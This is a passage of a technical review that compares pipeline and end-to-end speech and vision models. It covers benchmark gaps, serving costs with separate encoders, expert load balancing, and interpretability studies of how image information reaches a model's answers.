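Most of SALAD-7B's shortfall came from two benchmarks, MMSU and OpenBookQA, on which it scored more than 13 points lower than the original language model did on written questions. The pipeline lost 3.7 points on MMSU and 5.0 on OpenBookQA. Both benchmarks contain scientific terms that are rare in public speech recordings. In a pipeline, the recogniser only has to transcribe these terms correctly, because the language model has already learned them from text.

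Some speech models behave much like pipelines. Billa compared Ultravox, a speech model based on Llama-3.1-8B, with a pipeline of Whisper and the same language model. When sorting news items into four topics, the two systems agreed at a level of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched pipeline, at 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that depend on words.

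Models that produce speech also commonly generate text before sound. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) found that reasoning in text worked as well as reasoning in speech and took half as many tokens. A model labeled "end-to-end" may therefore still have an internal text stage.

### Separating the text channel from model strength

Most comparisons of finished systems use language models of different ability. The pipeline's lead over the speech model then has three parts:

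lead = strength difference − text-channel loss + direct-audio loss

The strength difference is how much better the pipeline's language model does on written questions than the speech model does. Each loss is how far a system's score falls when the questions are spoken. Three published comparisons give these values, in percentage points:

| Pipeline and speech model | Strength difference | Text-channel loss | Direct-audio loss | Pipeline's lead |
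|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, SALAD-7B | −0.6 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Recogniser with Qwen2.5-7B, retrained Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.86 | 2.15 | 1.72 | −1.29 |
| GPT-5 pipeline, GPT-realtime (mathematics) | 64.4 (assumed) | 15.7 | 4.3 (assumed) | 53.0 |

The mathematics results come from *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's speech model GPT-realtime solved 6.1% of spoken competition problems, and a pipeline built around GPT-5 solved 59.1%. But GPT-5 is a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, solving 74.8% of the problems in writing while GPT-4o solved 10.4%. The table assumes that GPT-realtime would do as well as GPT-4o on written problems. If so, the pipeline did better because of its language model, even though it lost 15.7 percentage points between its parts and the speech model lost 4.3 by processing audio directly. Lin and colleagues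 also caution that their comparison of commercial systems cannot isolate the effect of modality.

The researchers mainly attribute the pipeline's loss of 15.7 points not to speech recognition but to an additional language model, which condensed GPT-5's reasoning into spoken explanations and introduced contradictions. On a test that required exact strings from long documents, the pipeline scored 0.2%, while GPT-5 alone scored 80.8%. A pipeline can therefore lose information even when two language models exchange text, if one paraphrases the other.

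*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a speech model beat a pipeline after training that brought its reasoning on speech closer to its reasoning on text. The model, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 76.84% on spoken questions, against 75.55% for the pipeline. The training also improved its answers to written questions, and this higher accuracy accounts for about two thirds of its lead, so a pipeline that used the retrained model as its language model would have been a fairer comparison. Still, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy dropped slightly less than the pipeline's between written and spoken questions, which shows that a model can take audio directly without the large loss seen in SALAD-7B.

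### Tone and emotion

Those tests started from written questions, so the speaker's tone could not matter. By contrast, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used clips of actors speaking neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. Transcripts of these clips contain no clue to the emotion, so a pipeline could do no better than always guess the most common one, which would be right 16.9% of the time.

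The researchers also used recordings in which words and tone expressed the same emotion. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Neutral words: audio | Neutral words: audio and transcript | Emotional words: transcript | Emotional words: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 |

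On neutral sentences, these models scored 12 to 18 points above the best guess a pipeline could make, but they still misjudged about two thirds of the clips. When the words were emotional, audio noticeably helped only Qwen3-Omni. Adding the transcript of a neutral sentence cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 14 points, so the written words apparently outweighed the voice. For sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs, all the audio models scored below 32.6%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

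*When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) describes the same pattern in other research, in which models follow the words when words and voice disagree. The models may still contain information about the voice. Billa could estimate pitch and loudness from the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and concluded that training did too little to make the models use this information.

Billa's own emotion and sarcasm tests used clips from television shows. The pipeline scored 51.8% on emotion, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash and well above the three open speech models. Gemini did better on sarcasm, scoring 68.1% to the pipeline's 60.0%, but the two also use different language models, so Gemini's lead may not come from the audio.

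A small extra channel might supply what the transcript lacks. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes TextPro-SLM, which gives a language model text and a vector that represents how the speaker said it. Trained on only about 1,000 hours of audio, it recognised emotion, gender, age and accent better than the other speech models tested. A person can still read the text in this design but not the vector.

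### Noise and delay

Billa found pipelines more robust to background noise than speech models, even though noise can make a recogniser write the wrong words and the language model cannot return to the recording to check them. When background voices were as loud as the speaker (0 decibels), a pipeline with Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on tasks that depend on words. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.0 points higher than the pipeline at judging sentiment in clean audio but 5.6 points lower in this noise.

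*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the reverse when it compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a pipeline of Whisper and a closely matched language model. The speech model did better at every noise level, and its lead grew to 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. Possible reasons are that Whisper is less reliable in Korean than in English, and that answering a question can depend on an exact name, while a few correct words often reveal the topic of a news item. The Korean study also tested only one speech model, so neither result establishes which design works better in noise.

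The evidence on delay is more consistent. In a pipeline, the recogniser has to process the end of a question before the language model can answer it, and the synthesiser needs the first words of the reply before it can speak. Wu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation Coach*, measured this delay in an Amazon system that plays an employee so that managers can practise difficult conversations. The median was 4.2 seconds for the pipeline and 1.4 seconds for a speech model, Nova Sonic 2, even though every stage of the pipeline started passing on results before it had finished. The pipeline also cost an estimated $0.39 per session, compared with $0.05 for the speech model.

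Amazon still chose the pipeline because it kept to the employee's assigned personality better. To check whether this advantage came from the pipeline's strong language model, Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores were statistically equivalent on eight of nine measures, and they credit the pipeline design for the advantage. But Haiku may also follow instructions better than the language model inside Nova Sonic 2. Separating the two explanations would require testing a pipeline that uses Nova Sonic 2's language model.

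### Captions in place of images

Although a transcript can include every word of a spoken question, a caption cannot include everything in a picture. A 100-token caption drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most 100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,660 bits. The larger SigLIP 2 encoder described earlier passes on almost 300,000 numbers per image. Many of these numbers may be redundant or useless for a given question, but all of them are still available to the language model after it receives the question.

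Suppose a captioner describes a photograph as "a man cooking at a stove, with a clock on the wall behind him", and a user then asks what time it is. The caption does not include the time, so the language model cannot infer it from the caption. If the language model can send the captioner the question "What time does the clock show?", the captioner can process the photograph again and return "ten past four".

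Follow-up questions recover only part of what a caption omits. If the caption had not mentioned the clock, the language model might not have known what to ask. The captioner may also misread the clock, and some details, such as the exact shape of a curve, are hard to put into words. As an invented example, suppose the caption covers 40% of the details users ask about. For the rest, the language model asks the right follow-up question 70% of the time, and the captioner answers it correctly 90% of the time. The pipeline then has the right detail in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 78% of cases.

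Giving the captioner the question at the start would avoid many of these omissions. But the captioner might then work out the answer itself and pass on only its conclusion, which would leave less of the reasoning in readable text.

For many reasoning problems, a detailed caption is enough. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) tested a text-only model with 8 billion parameters on ViRL39K, a set of reasoning problems with images. The model solved more than 75% of the problems from captions written by vision-language models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. This does not show that captions work as well as images, because the same reasoner would have to be tested with the images directly. The captioners were also at least four times the size of the reasoner.

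A text-only reasoner can be stronger, as GPT-5 was in the voice comparison. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on images and text made models worse at mathematics problems without images. A pipeline avoids this because its reasoner is never trained on images. This decline does not always happen, since Kimi K2.5's text scores rose after reinforcement learning on images.

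Writing a description can also help a model that still has the image. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), a vision-language model's score improved to 46.1% when it described the image and then reasoned with both the description and the image. Some of the success of caption pipelines may therefore come from describing the image first, which does not require separate models.

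A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only its input. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) gives a vision-language model either images, its own captions of them, or correct captions that list each object and its location. The difference in performance between images and the model's own captions measures how much is lost by using text instead of images. The difference between its own captions and the correct ones measures how much is lost because the model failed to perceive or describe something.

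### What the readable messages reveal

*MTVA-Bench* (2026) describes a caller who asks a courier company to change a delivery date. The recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The language model submits the request before the caller has agreed to the new date, receives an error, and tells the caller that everything is confirmed. The pipeline's written record shows which number the language model received and what it did next, whereas a score for the whole call would show only that the call failed.

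This record also lets testers judge each part on the information it had. In *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) assess a pipeline's language model on the transcript it received and the text it wrote. A direct speech-to-speech model has no such text, so they transcribe its spoken replies.

A reader can't tell from the record whether a message is true. The wrong tracking number looks as plausible as the right one, and the reader can find the mistake only by checking the recording or asking the caller. Similarly, a caption that describes a man as "suspicious" includes a judgement without the visual evidence for it.

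The record also doesn't show how either part produced its text. Billa found that 81% of the news items that Ultravox and its matched pipeline both misclassified in the same way had a correct transcript. Someone checking those transcripts would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake happened inside the language model.

Text recovered from inside a speech model is a less reliable record of the information the model used than a pipeline's transcript. Billa decoded words from the last layer of Ultravox and gave them to a separate copy of its language model. The copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's almost perfectly on news topics (0.94) but hardly at all on sentiment (0.14), so Ultravox must have used information about sentiment that the decoded words did not contain. In a pipeline, the language model receives nothing about the recording except the transcript.

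## Memory, speed and serving costs of separate parts

Comparisons of training loss leave out the cost of serving the model. Operators pay for all the GPUs used for serving, including any that hold weights but sit idle. Giving the encoder its own GPUs has greatly shortened waits for requests with many images, but it often wastes capacity on small clusters. Modality-specific weights inside the transformer use extra memory, and some of the hardware holding them sits idle when a batch is mostly text.

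### How a model answers a request with an image

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows. An encoder-based model first encodes the photograph. In the next stage, prefill, the language model processes all image and text tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. In the last stage, decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time.

Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the model stores their keys and values in GPU memory, in the KV cache. Encoding and prefill process many tokens at once, and arithmetic usually limits their speed. Decode spends most of its time reading weights and cached vectors from memory.

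*ModServe* (Qiu, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) found that encoding accounted for 79% of the wait for the first token in Llama 3.2 11B, 54% in NVLM-D-72B and 25% in InternVL-26B. The share is high in Llama 3.2 partly because only a few of its layers process image tokens, which shortens prefill. When all stages run on the same GPUs, a request with many images can also delay short text questions that arrive after it.

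### Moving the encoder to its own machines

The encoder doesn't need the user's question or the language model's weights, so it can run on separate GPUs and send its output over a network. *Efficiently Serving Large Multimodal Models Using EPD Disaggregation* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts encoding, prefill and decode on three separate groups of GPUs. The model and its weights stay the same, so its answers should too, but none of the studies of encoder placement measures answer quality. An encoder-free model is faster to train at equal FLOPs, but it has no encoder to move to other GPUs.

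Running the image encoder on a separate machine sends fairly little data over the network. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, or 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. The KV cache for the same tokens takes about 300 megabytes, because each of the model's 32 blocks stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers for every token. Separating the encoder therefore requires much less data transfer than separating prefill from decode, which involves sending the KV cache.

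Qiu and colleagues found that 99% of transfers took no more than 5 milliseconds over InfiniBand, a fast network for data centres. Over ordinary Ethernet, the median transfer took 100 milliseconds. In a test of InternVL-26B under heavy load, separation shortened the wait for the first token by 46% with InfiniBand and 35% with Ethernet.

The operator can also add encoders without adding copies of the language model. Images in the same request do not attend to one another during encoding, so several encoders can share the work. Splitting a single encoder across GPUs works less well. In LMSYS's *EPD Disaggregation* (2026), encoding four images with Qwen2.5-VL-72B took 492 milliseconds on two GPUs, 466 on four and 524 on eight, because the GPUs spent too much time communicating. The language model is much larger and may need all eight GPUs.

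An encoder GPU also has more free memory because it does not store the language model. In the three models that Singh and colleagues tested, this reduced the memory used for weights by 78% to 96%. With MiniCPM-V 2.6, the maximum number of 12-megapixel images per request rose from 7 to 49.

Encoder outputs are easy to reuse because they depend only on the image. If many users send the same company logo, the operator can encode it once and store the result. The default 4-gigabyte cache in LMSYS's software would hold encoder outputs for more than 800 images at LLaVA-1.5's output size. Keys and values inside the language model also depend on any text before the image, so a server can reuse them only when that text matches exactly.

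vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* also recommends a cache that all users share. However, both LMSYS and vLLM ran their benchmarks on random images, so caching probably contributed little to their measured gains. The saving in practice depends on how often users send the same images.

### Gains under heavy image traffic

These are some of the main results, all for requests that often contain several images or video frames:

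| Study | Hardware | Workload | Baseline | Result with separate encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 8 A100 GPUs | Questions about videos, 64 frames each | All stages on the same GPUs | Average wait for first token falls from 3.11 to 1.00 seconds |
| Qiu and colleagues | 128 A100 GPUs | Request times and image counts from Microsoft's Azure | 32 complete copies of the model | 3.3 to 5.5 times the throughput within set time limits |
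| LMSYS | 5 or 6 H20 GPUs | About 4 images per request | One complete copy on 4 GPUs | Wait for first token 6 to 8 times shorter |
| vLLM | 4 A100 GPUs | 4 images and 400 text tokens per request | Four complete copies | 12 requests per second instead of 6 |

Much of the gain that Singh and colleagues found comes from encoding images in parallel. Without it, the average wait for requests with eight images rose from 1.74 to 4.27 seconds. Parallel encoding can also be done without separate machines. The vLLM team had already introduced a version in which the same GPUs encode different images and then run the language model together. The team reports that this greatly shortens the wait. Singh and colleagues do not report using this method in their baselines, and a baseline that used it might have reduced their advantage.

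Singh and colleagues also report the share of requests that met a time limit, which can make a moderate improvement look dramatic. In the video test, the first token had to arrive within 3.1 seconds, and the two baselines averaged 3.11 and 3.08 seconds at one request per second. A small speed-up could therefore have brought many requests under the limit.

In the Azure comparison, moving the encoders shortened the average wait by 27% for Llama 3.2 and 46% for InternVL. The rest of the improvement came from better scheduling and routing. When the system could add or remove GPUs over a day that included a surge of images, it needed 41% fewer GPUs than the baseline for Llama 3.2 and 25% fewer for InternVL. The baseline had to add whole copies of the model to gain encoding capacity.

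LMSYS gave the separated system more hardware than the baseline. Throughput roughly doubled at the higher request rates, so if the version with six GPUs achieved this, throughput per GPU rose by about a third. The vLLM comparison used equal hardware but allowed up to 20 seconds for the first token, far longer than most chat users would accept. With one image and a short text, separation raised the sustainable rate only from 23 to 24 requests per second.

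The benefit also depends on the type of processor and the modality. Encoding takes up more of the wait on Huawei's Ascend processors than on GPUs, and Singh and colleagues shortened the wait by 35% on Ascend, compared with 24% on GPUs. For a speech model that received 24 recordings per request, separation raised the sustainable request rate by only 15%.

### Small clusters and idle encoders

When only a few GPUs are available, reserving some for the encoder can leave the language model short of capacity. Papaioannou and Doudali (2026), in *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, compared running the whole model on four H100 GPUs with giving two GPUs to the encoder and two to the language model.

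The split left about 60% to 70% of total GPU capacity idle. It still helped InternVL-38B, which spends most of the wait for the first token on encoding and took about 50% longer per token without the split. LLaVA-72B, which spends little time on encoding, was about 50% faster without it. The researchers' system keeps all stages on the same GPUs and processes light requests before heavy ones. They report waits for the first token up to 9.3 times shorter than with a separate encoder.

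A separate encoder can save energy even when its GPU is mostly idle. *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared running a complete copy of the model on each of three L40S GPUs with giving each stage its own GPU. Separating the stages used 13% to 37% less GPU energy per request across four models. With Qwen3-VL at four requests per second, the encoder GPU was busy only 6.7% of the time.

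However, the average wait for the first token rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds at four requests per second, and from 0.20 to 1.16 seconds at 20 requests per second. Throughput was nearly identical, but both arrangements received requests at the same rate, so this is weak evidence about which could handle more. At the lower rate, one GPU could do all the decoding, so running fewer complete copies might also have saved energy, but the researchers always used all three GPUs.

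Every added component also has to be the right size. On 64 GPUs, Qiu and colleagues' separated system did better than complete copies of the model in most configurations. It did worse with 12 language models and 16 encoders, because the complete copies had 16 of each. Singh and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen configurations sustained an average of 0.56 requests per second, while the configuration their optimiser chose sustained 1.25.

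A configuration that works well can also perform poorly when traffic changes. When Singh and colleagues increased the length of most answers from 50 to 500 tokens, a system that could reassign GPUs between stages took 28 seconds on average to finish a request, while one that kept its original allocation took 61 seconds.

Newer designs try to avoid tying up expensive GPUs. *TriInfer* reallocates GPUs between stages, and *EAServe* (2026) lets encoder GPUs do some of the prefill. LMSYS's *Heterogeneous CPU + GPU EPD Disaggregation to Boost VLM Serving* (2026) moves encoding to the servers' existing CPUs. NVIDIA's *Encoder Disaggregation*, a guide to its serving software, describes keeping all stages together as easier to set up for small deployments.

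### Memory for modality-specific weights

Modality-specific weights inside the transformer mainly increase memory use. A Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) with 7 billion active parameters and two modalities stores nearly 14 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take about 28 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a fully shared model. The extra 14 gigabytes could hold the KV cache for about 27,000 tokens in a model like LLaVA-1.5.

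The extra weights need not slow down text generation, since a text token uses only the text weights, but they may have contributed to MoT's slower training steps. If the model writes only text and decode has its own GPUs, those GPUs do not need the image weights, because prefill has already computed the image's keys and values. None of the encoder studies above tests this arrangement. A learned router would rule it out, since the router might send a text token to any expert.

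### Uneven batches

Spreading the weights over several GPUs saves memory on each one but can leave some of them idle. Suppose a model has two equally large feed-forward layers, one for text and one for images, each on its own GPU that processes 1,000 tokens per millisecond. If a batch contains 9,000 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, the image GPU finishes in 1 millisecond and then sits idle for 8 milliseconds until the text GPU is done.

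The image GPU finishes after 1 millisecond and then waits 8 milliseconds for the text GPU, because the next attention step needs both results. An even division of the work would have taken 5 milliseconds. If a share p of the tokens is text, the two GPUs use this fraction of their combined capacity:

1 / (2 × max(p, 1 − p))

If one GPU holds the text layer and another holds the image layer, a batch of 10,000 tokens that is 90% text uses 56% of their combined capacity. Storing both layers on both GPUs would cut the time to 5 milliseconds but double the memory for these weights. With ten GPUs, the operator could assign nine to text and one to images, which matches the mix in this batch. But if half the tokens in the next batch were from images, the one image GPU would need 5 milliseconds to process its 5,000 tokens, and the group would use only 20% of its capacity.

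During decode, a model that writes only text would leave the image GPU idle. The time lost may be smaller than in the example, because decode time depends more on reading weights than on the number of tokens.

Developers can match the training data to the experts, as Lin and colleagues did, but operators can't control what users send. In the Azure traffic, image requests and text requests peaked at largely unrelated times. A forecasting method that works well for text traffic had an average error of 79%.

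Learned routing does not remove the problem. According to *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026), training can balance the total load on each expert even when text and image tokens prefer different ones. The preferences cancel out at the training mix and stop cancelling when the mix changes. If the loads are equal at an image share f₀, the squared imbalance at another share f is

(f − f₀)² ‖a − b‖²

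where a and b list the shares of image and text tokens that go to each expert. Suppose one expert receives 80% of image tokens and 20% of text tokens, and a second expert receives the rest. With equal amounts of text and images, both have the same load. With 90% text, the second expert receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the tokens. On the GPUs in the example, this batch would take 7.4 milliseconds, less than the 9 with fixed routing but more than the ideal 5.

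The opposite imbalance also occurs. *ReaLB* (2026) describes large prefill batches in which image tokens dominate, so the GPUs holding the experts that receive most of those tokens repeatedly finish last. *Relax Within, Balance Across* proposes a training method that balances the average load from images and text separately. In four vision-language models, this method spread the load more evenly with little change in average accuracy.

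## What separation lets an inspector see, and what it costs

Separating modalities could be worth the extra memory and idle GPUs if it made a model easier to understand. How much it helps depends on the kind of separation. With an image encoder, everything the language model receives from an image crosses one known connection. Separate weights inside the transformer don't confine image information in this way, because attention copies it into the text tokens, which the text weights then process.

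### Why separate weights do not mean separate information

In a Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT), text and image tokens pass through different weights in every block, so an inspector might expect the text weights to deal only with language. One attention step shows why they do not. For a text token t, the block computes

hₜ = xₜ + Σⱼ aₜⱼ uⱼ + Σᵢ aₜᵢ uᵢ

yₜ = hₜ + F_text(N(hₜ))

The index j runs over the text tokens that t attends to, and i runs over the image tokens. Each a is an attention weight, and each u is a token's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. The sum over i adds weighted image content to the text token's vector, and the text feed-forward layer F_text takes the total as its input.

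Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the second stores an object's colour. The word "colour" in a question starts as (1, 0). Its attention puts 70% of the weight on other words, whose u is (0.5, 0), and 30% on a patch of a red car, whose u is (0, 2). Its new vector is (1 + 0.7 × 0.5, 0.3 × 2) = (1.35, 0.6). The 0.6 comes entirely from the image, and the text feed-forward layer can use it to make the word "red" more likely, even though no image token has passed through that layer.

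The effect builds up over many blocks. The modality score that Bo and colleagues use to guide routing gives a rough idea of how fast. A text token starts at 1 and an image token at 0, and each block updates a token's score M to

M′ = (‖a‖ M̃ + ‖x‖ M) / (‖a‖ + ‖x‖)

where M̃ is the average score of the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention, ‖a‖ is the length of the vector that attention adds, and ‖x‖ is the length of the token's own vector. If a text token gives 30% of its attention to the image and ‖a‖ is a quarter of ‖x‖, its score falls to (0.25 × 0.7 + 1) / 1.25 = 0.94. After 20 such blocks, if the other text tokens change in the same way, it is down to about 0.29. An MoT would still send the token through text weights. The score tracks only where a vector's contents came from, so it can't tell useful image information from noise.

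In two real models, including LLaVA-1.5, Bo and colleagues found no clear boundary between tokens specific to one modality and tokens that mixed both. Within the same layer, some tokens stayed specific to their modality while others did not, and the pattern differed between the models.

Switching off an MoT's image weights also doesn't show which part does what. If the model can no longer read clocks, the step that failed could be in the image weights or in text weights that depended on their output.

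An encoder finishes processing an image before the model combines it with text. An inspector can replace the encoder's output with its output for another image, and any change in the answer must come from the replaced vectors. An encoder-free model also has a single entry point for images, but the vectors at that point contain only pixel values. An encoder has already done much of the recognition by the time it produces its output, so a simple classifier can test what the output vectors contain, as Zheng, Ma and colleagues did with SigLIP 2.

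In an encoder-based model, this access ends where the encoder connects to the language model. From the language model's first block onwards, the text tokens absorb image information, as they do in an MoT. Only a pipeline whose parts exchange text keeps the information in a form a person can read.

### How the early layers replace an encoder

A model without an encoder must recognise images in its main transformer. Chen and colleagues measured how this develops in matched pairs of models with and without an encoder. In the encoder-free model with 8 billion parameters, image tokens received 0.217 of the attention at layer 12 early in training. After the model's loss on image data dropped suddenly, its early layers had begun to produce image vectors worth attending to, and the share was 0.645. This was close to the share in the encoder-based model, whose attention to the image was high at both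 points.

They also retrained the encoder-free models so that each image token could attend only to earlier tokens, a restriction that ordinary image encoders don't have. The restricted models needed about 1% less compute to reach the same text loss, but on average about 1% more to reach the same loss on text that accompanies images. This disadvantage grew with the compute budget, which suggests that larger models make more use of encoder-like attention between image patches.

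Removing the encoder also changed how tokens were routed to experts. Chen and colleagues measured how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an equal share. With 8 of 256 experts used per token, an equal share is 3.1% of the tokens, so a value of 3 would mean that the busiest expert processes 12.5% of them. In the four largest sizes, image tokens were more concentrated on a few experts without an encoder than with one, while text tokens were routed similarly in both designs. Some experts may therefore have taken over part of the encoder's function.

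An encoder-free model therefore still has something like an encoder, but without a fixed boundary. It occupies early layers that also process text, so an inspector has to estimate its extent from measurements. A high share of attention shows that tokens draw on the image, and a concentrated load shows which experts are used most, but neither shows what is being computed. Disabling the experts used most for images and testing whether the model can still recognise objects would give more direct evidence of what those experts do.

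### How image information reaches the answer

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) traced image information through trained models by changing vectors inside them. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-4B, an encoder-based model. They ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers, then copied the question's text-token vectors from one run into the other in every layer. If the answer changed to match the run the vectors came from, the model was relying on image information that had already moved into the text tokens. If it did not, the last token, which produces the answer, was reading the image tokens directly.

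The table gives the share of answers that followed the text tokens:

| Task | Drawn shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% |
| Position of one object in the picture | 0% | 90% |

The route therefore depends on the question and the kind of image. It can also depend on the wording of the prompt, because the model relied more on the text tokens to name objects when the prompt listed the possible answers. The main findings held in two other model families, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, and in larger versions of Qwen3-VL, although all the tests used very short answers.

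On spatial questions about ordinary photographs, an inspector who examined only the image tokens in the later layers would miss the information that decides the answer. All three model families have a separate image encoder, but image information still reached the text tokens.

Salazar and colleagues also found that a common test can mislead. When they blocked the last token from attending to the image in every layer, which closes the route the model normally uses to name objects, accuracy did not fall. The model switched to the text tokens, which also contained the answer. When they replaced the image with noise and inserted the text vectors from the original run, the model still correctly named 82% of objects in natural images.

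An inspector who had only blocked the direct route would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use it. The same problem could arise when someone switches off image-only weights or an expert. If nothing changes, the part may be useless, or another part may have taken over its role. Swapping in vectors from a second image tests more directly what the model normally uses.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that blocking only the final token does not fully stop image information from reaching the answer. It measures the effect of blocking each text token separately to identify which ones receive the information.

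### A shared model with a narrow channel

The clearest single channel for image information found so far inside a transformer is in a model that uses the same weights for text and images. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on text and images together and can generate both. The other four, including LLaVA and Pixtral, started from pretrained language models.

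In all six, a special marker token follows each image. The researchers blocked text tokens from attending either to this marker or to all the image tokens before it. Scores are accuracy on VQAv2, a set of image questions, and CIDEr on captions:

| Model and test | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
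| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the image information that reaches the text passes through a single marker token. Emu3 depends on the marker for captions, but its performance on questions fell more when it could not attend to the image tokens than when it could not attend to the marker. LLaVA barely uses the marker and spreads the information over many image tokens.

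A channel this narrow is easier to inspect. When Serra and colleagues copied the marker's vector from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another, Chameleon's answer switched to the first animal about 90% of the time, and Emu3's about 75%. The same change had no measurable effect on LLaVA. Serra and colleagues point out that the narrow channel also helps attackers, because a small change to one token can alter the whole answer.

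Chameleon also keeps its text and image vectors in different regions of the space, even though the same weights process both. The median cosine similarity between them stayed below 0.10 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In LLaVA, it rose to 0.5 in the late layers. Whether a model uses the same weights for text and images therefore doesn't determine how well it separates their information.

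Sharing weights may not cause the narrow channel, because the models also differ in their training data, image tokens and whether they learned to generate images. Serra and colleagues suspect a combination of joint training from scratch, image generation and image tokens that represent local detail instead of meaning. Janus, which generates images but started from a language model, has no narrow channel.

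The channel does not seem to be necessary for good performance either. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the marker hidden, which forced them to pass image information through other tokens. The models recovered most of their performance with the marker blocked and performed about as well as before with all tokens visible. On these tests, at least, the easily traced design and the harder-to-trace one performed about equally well.

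Shared models may divide their work in other ways that a diagram of the weights doesn't show. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) describes earlier research on circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. In that research, models without experts used largely separate circuits for the visual and written versions of the same task, although the vectors between those circuits had much in common.

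### Whether an image expert has an understandable job

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) counted which experts in a mixture of experts processed 3,840 image patches and an equal number of text tokens. Many experts processed far more tokens from one modality than from the other. Text experts typically drew 60% to 80% of their tokens from text, and image experts were more heavily skewed toward images.

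An inspector who knows which modality an expert handles still knows little about what that expert does. In *MoTE* (2025), text and image tokens used different experts, but this pattern hardly changed between tasks. Tong and colleagues found that their image experts were general-purpose too. How often an expert was used varied by only about 15% between the stages of generating an image, from almost pure noise to the finished picture. Image recognition may also be spread across many experts. According to *VisMMOE* (2026), image tokens in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B are scattered over many of the 128 experts in each layer, while text tokens concentrate on fewer.

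Experts sometimes take on narrower visual roles. *MoE-ViE* (2026) puts experts inside an image encoder. In one example picture, one expert mainly processed the patches showing a dog's ears, and another mainly processed those showing the eyes and nose. One picture is not enough to tell whether the first expert processes ears in general, pointed shapes, or something else in those patches.

Most detailed research on what experts do comes from text-only models, and its findings conflict. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether individual neurons, the numbers inside a feed-forward layer, correspond to single concepts. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from one or more neurons in 12 models. Classifiers using a single neuron from an expert often did almost as well as those using many neurons, while classifiers using a single neuron from an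 ordinary feed-forward layer did much worse.

The test method gives experts an advantage. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from any layer and, in a mixture of experts, from any expert. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer where an ordinary model has one feed-forward layer, so it has many more chances at a good result. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

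Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe each expert in one sentence, based on the 20 passages to which the expert contributed most. A second language model used the description to guess which of 20 other passages had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. One expert, for example, closes brackets in mathematical formatting code. The researchers also had a language model write new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts, and checked the sentences by hand. On sentences written for it, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select an expert on sentences written for other experts.

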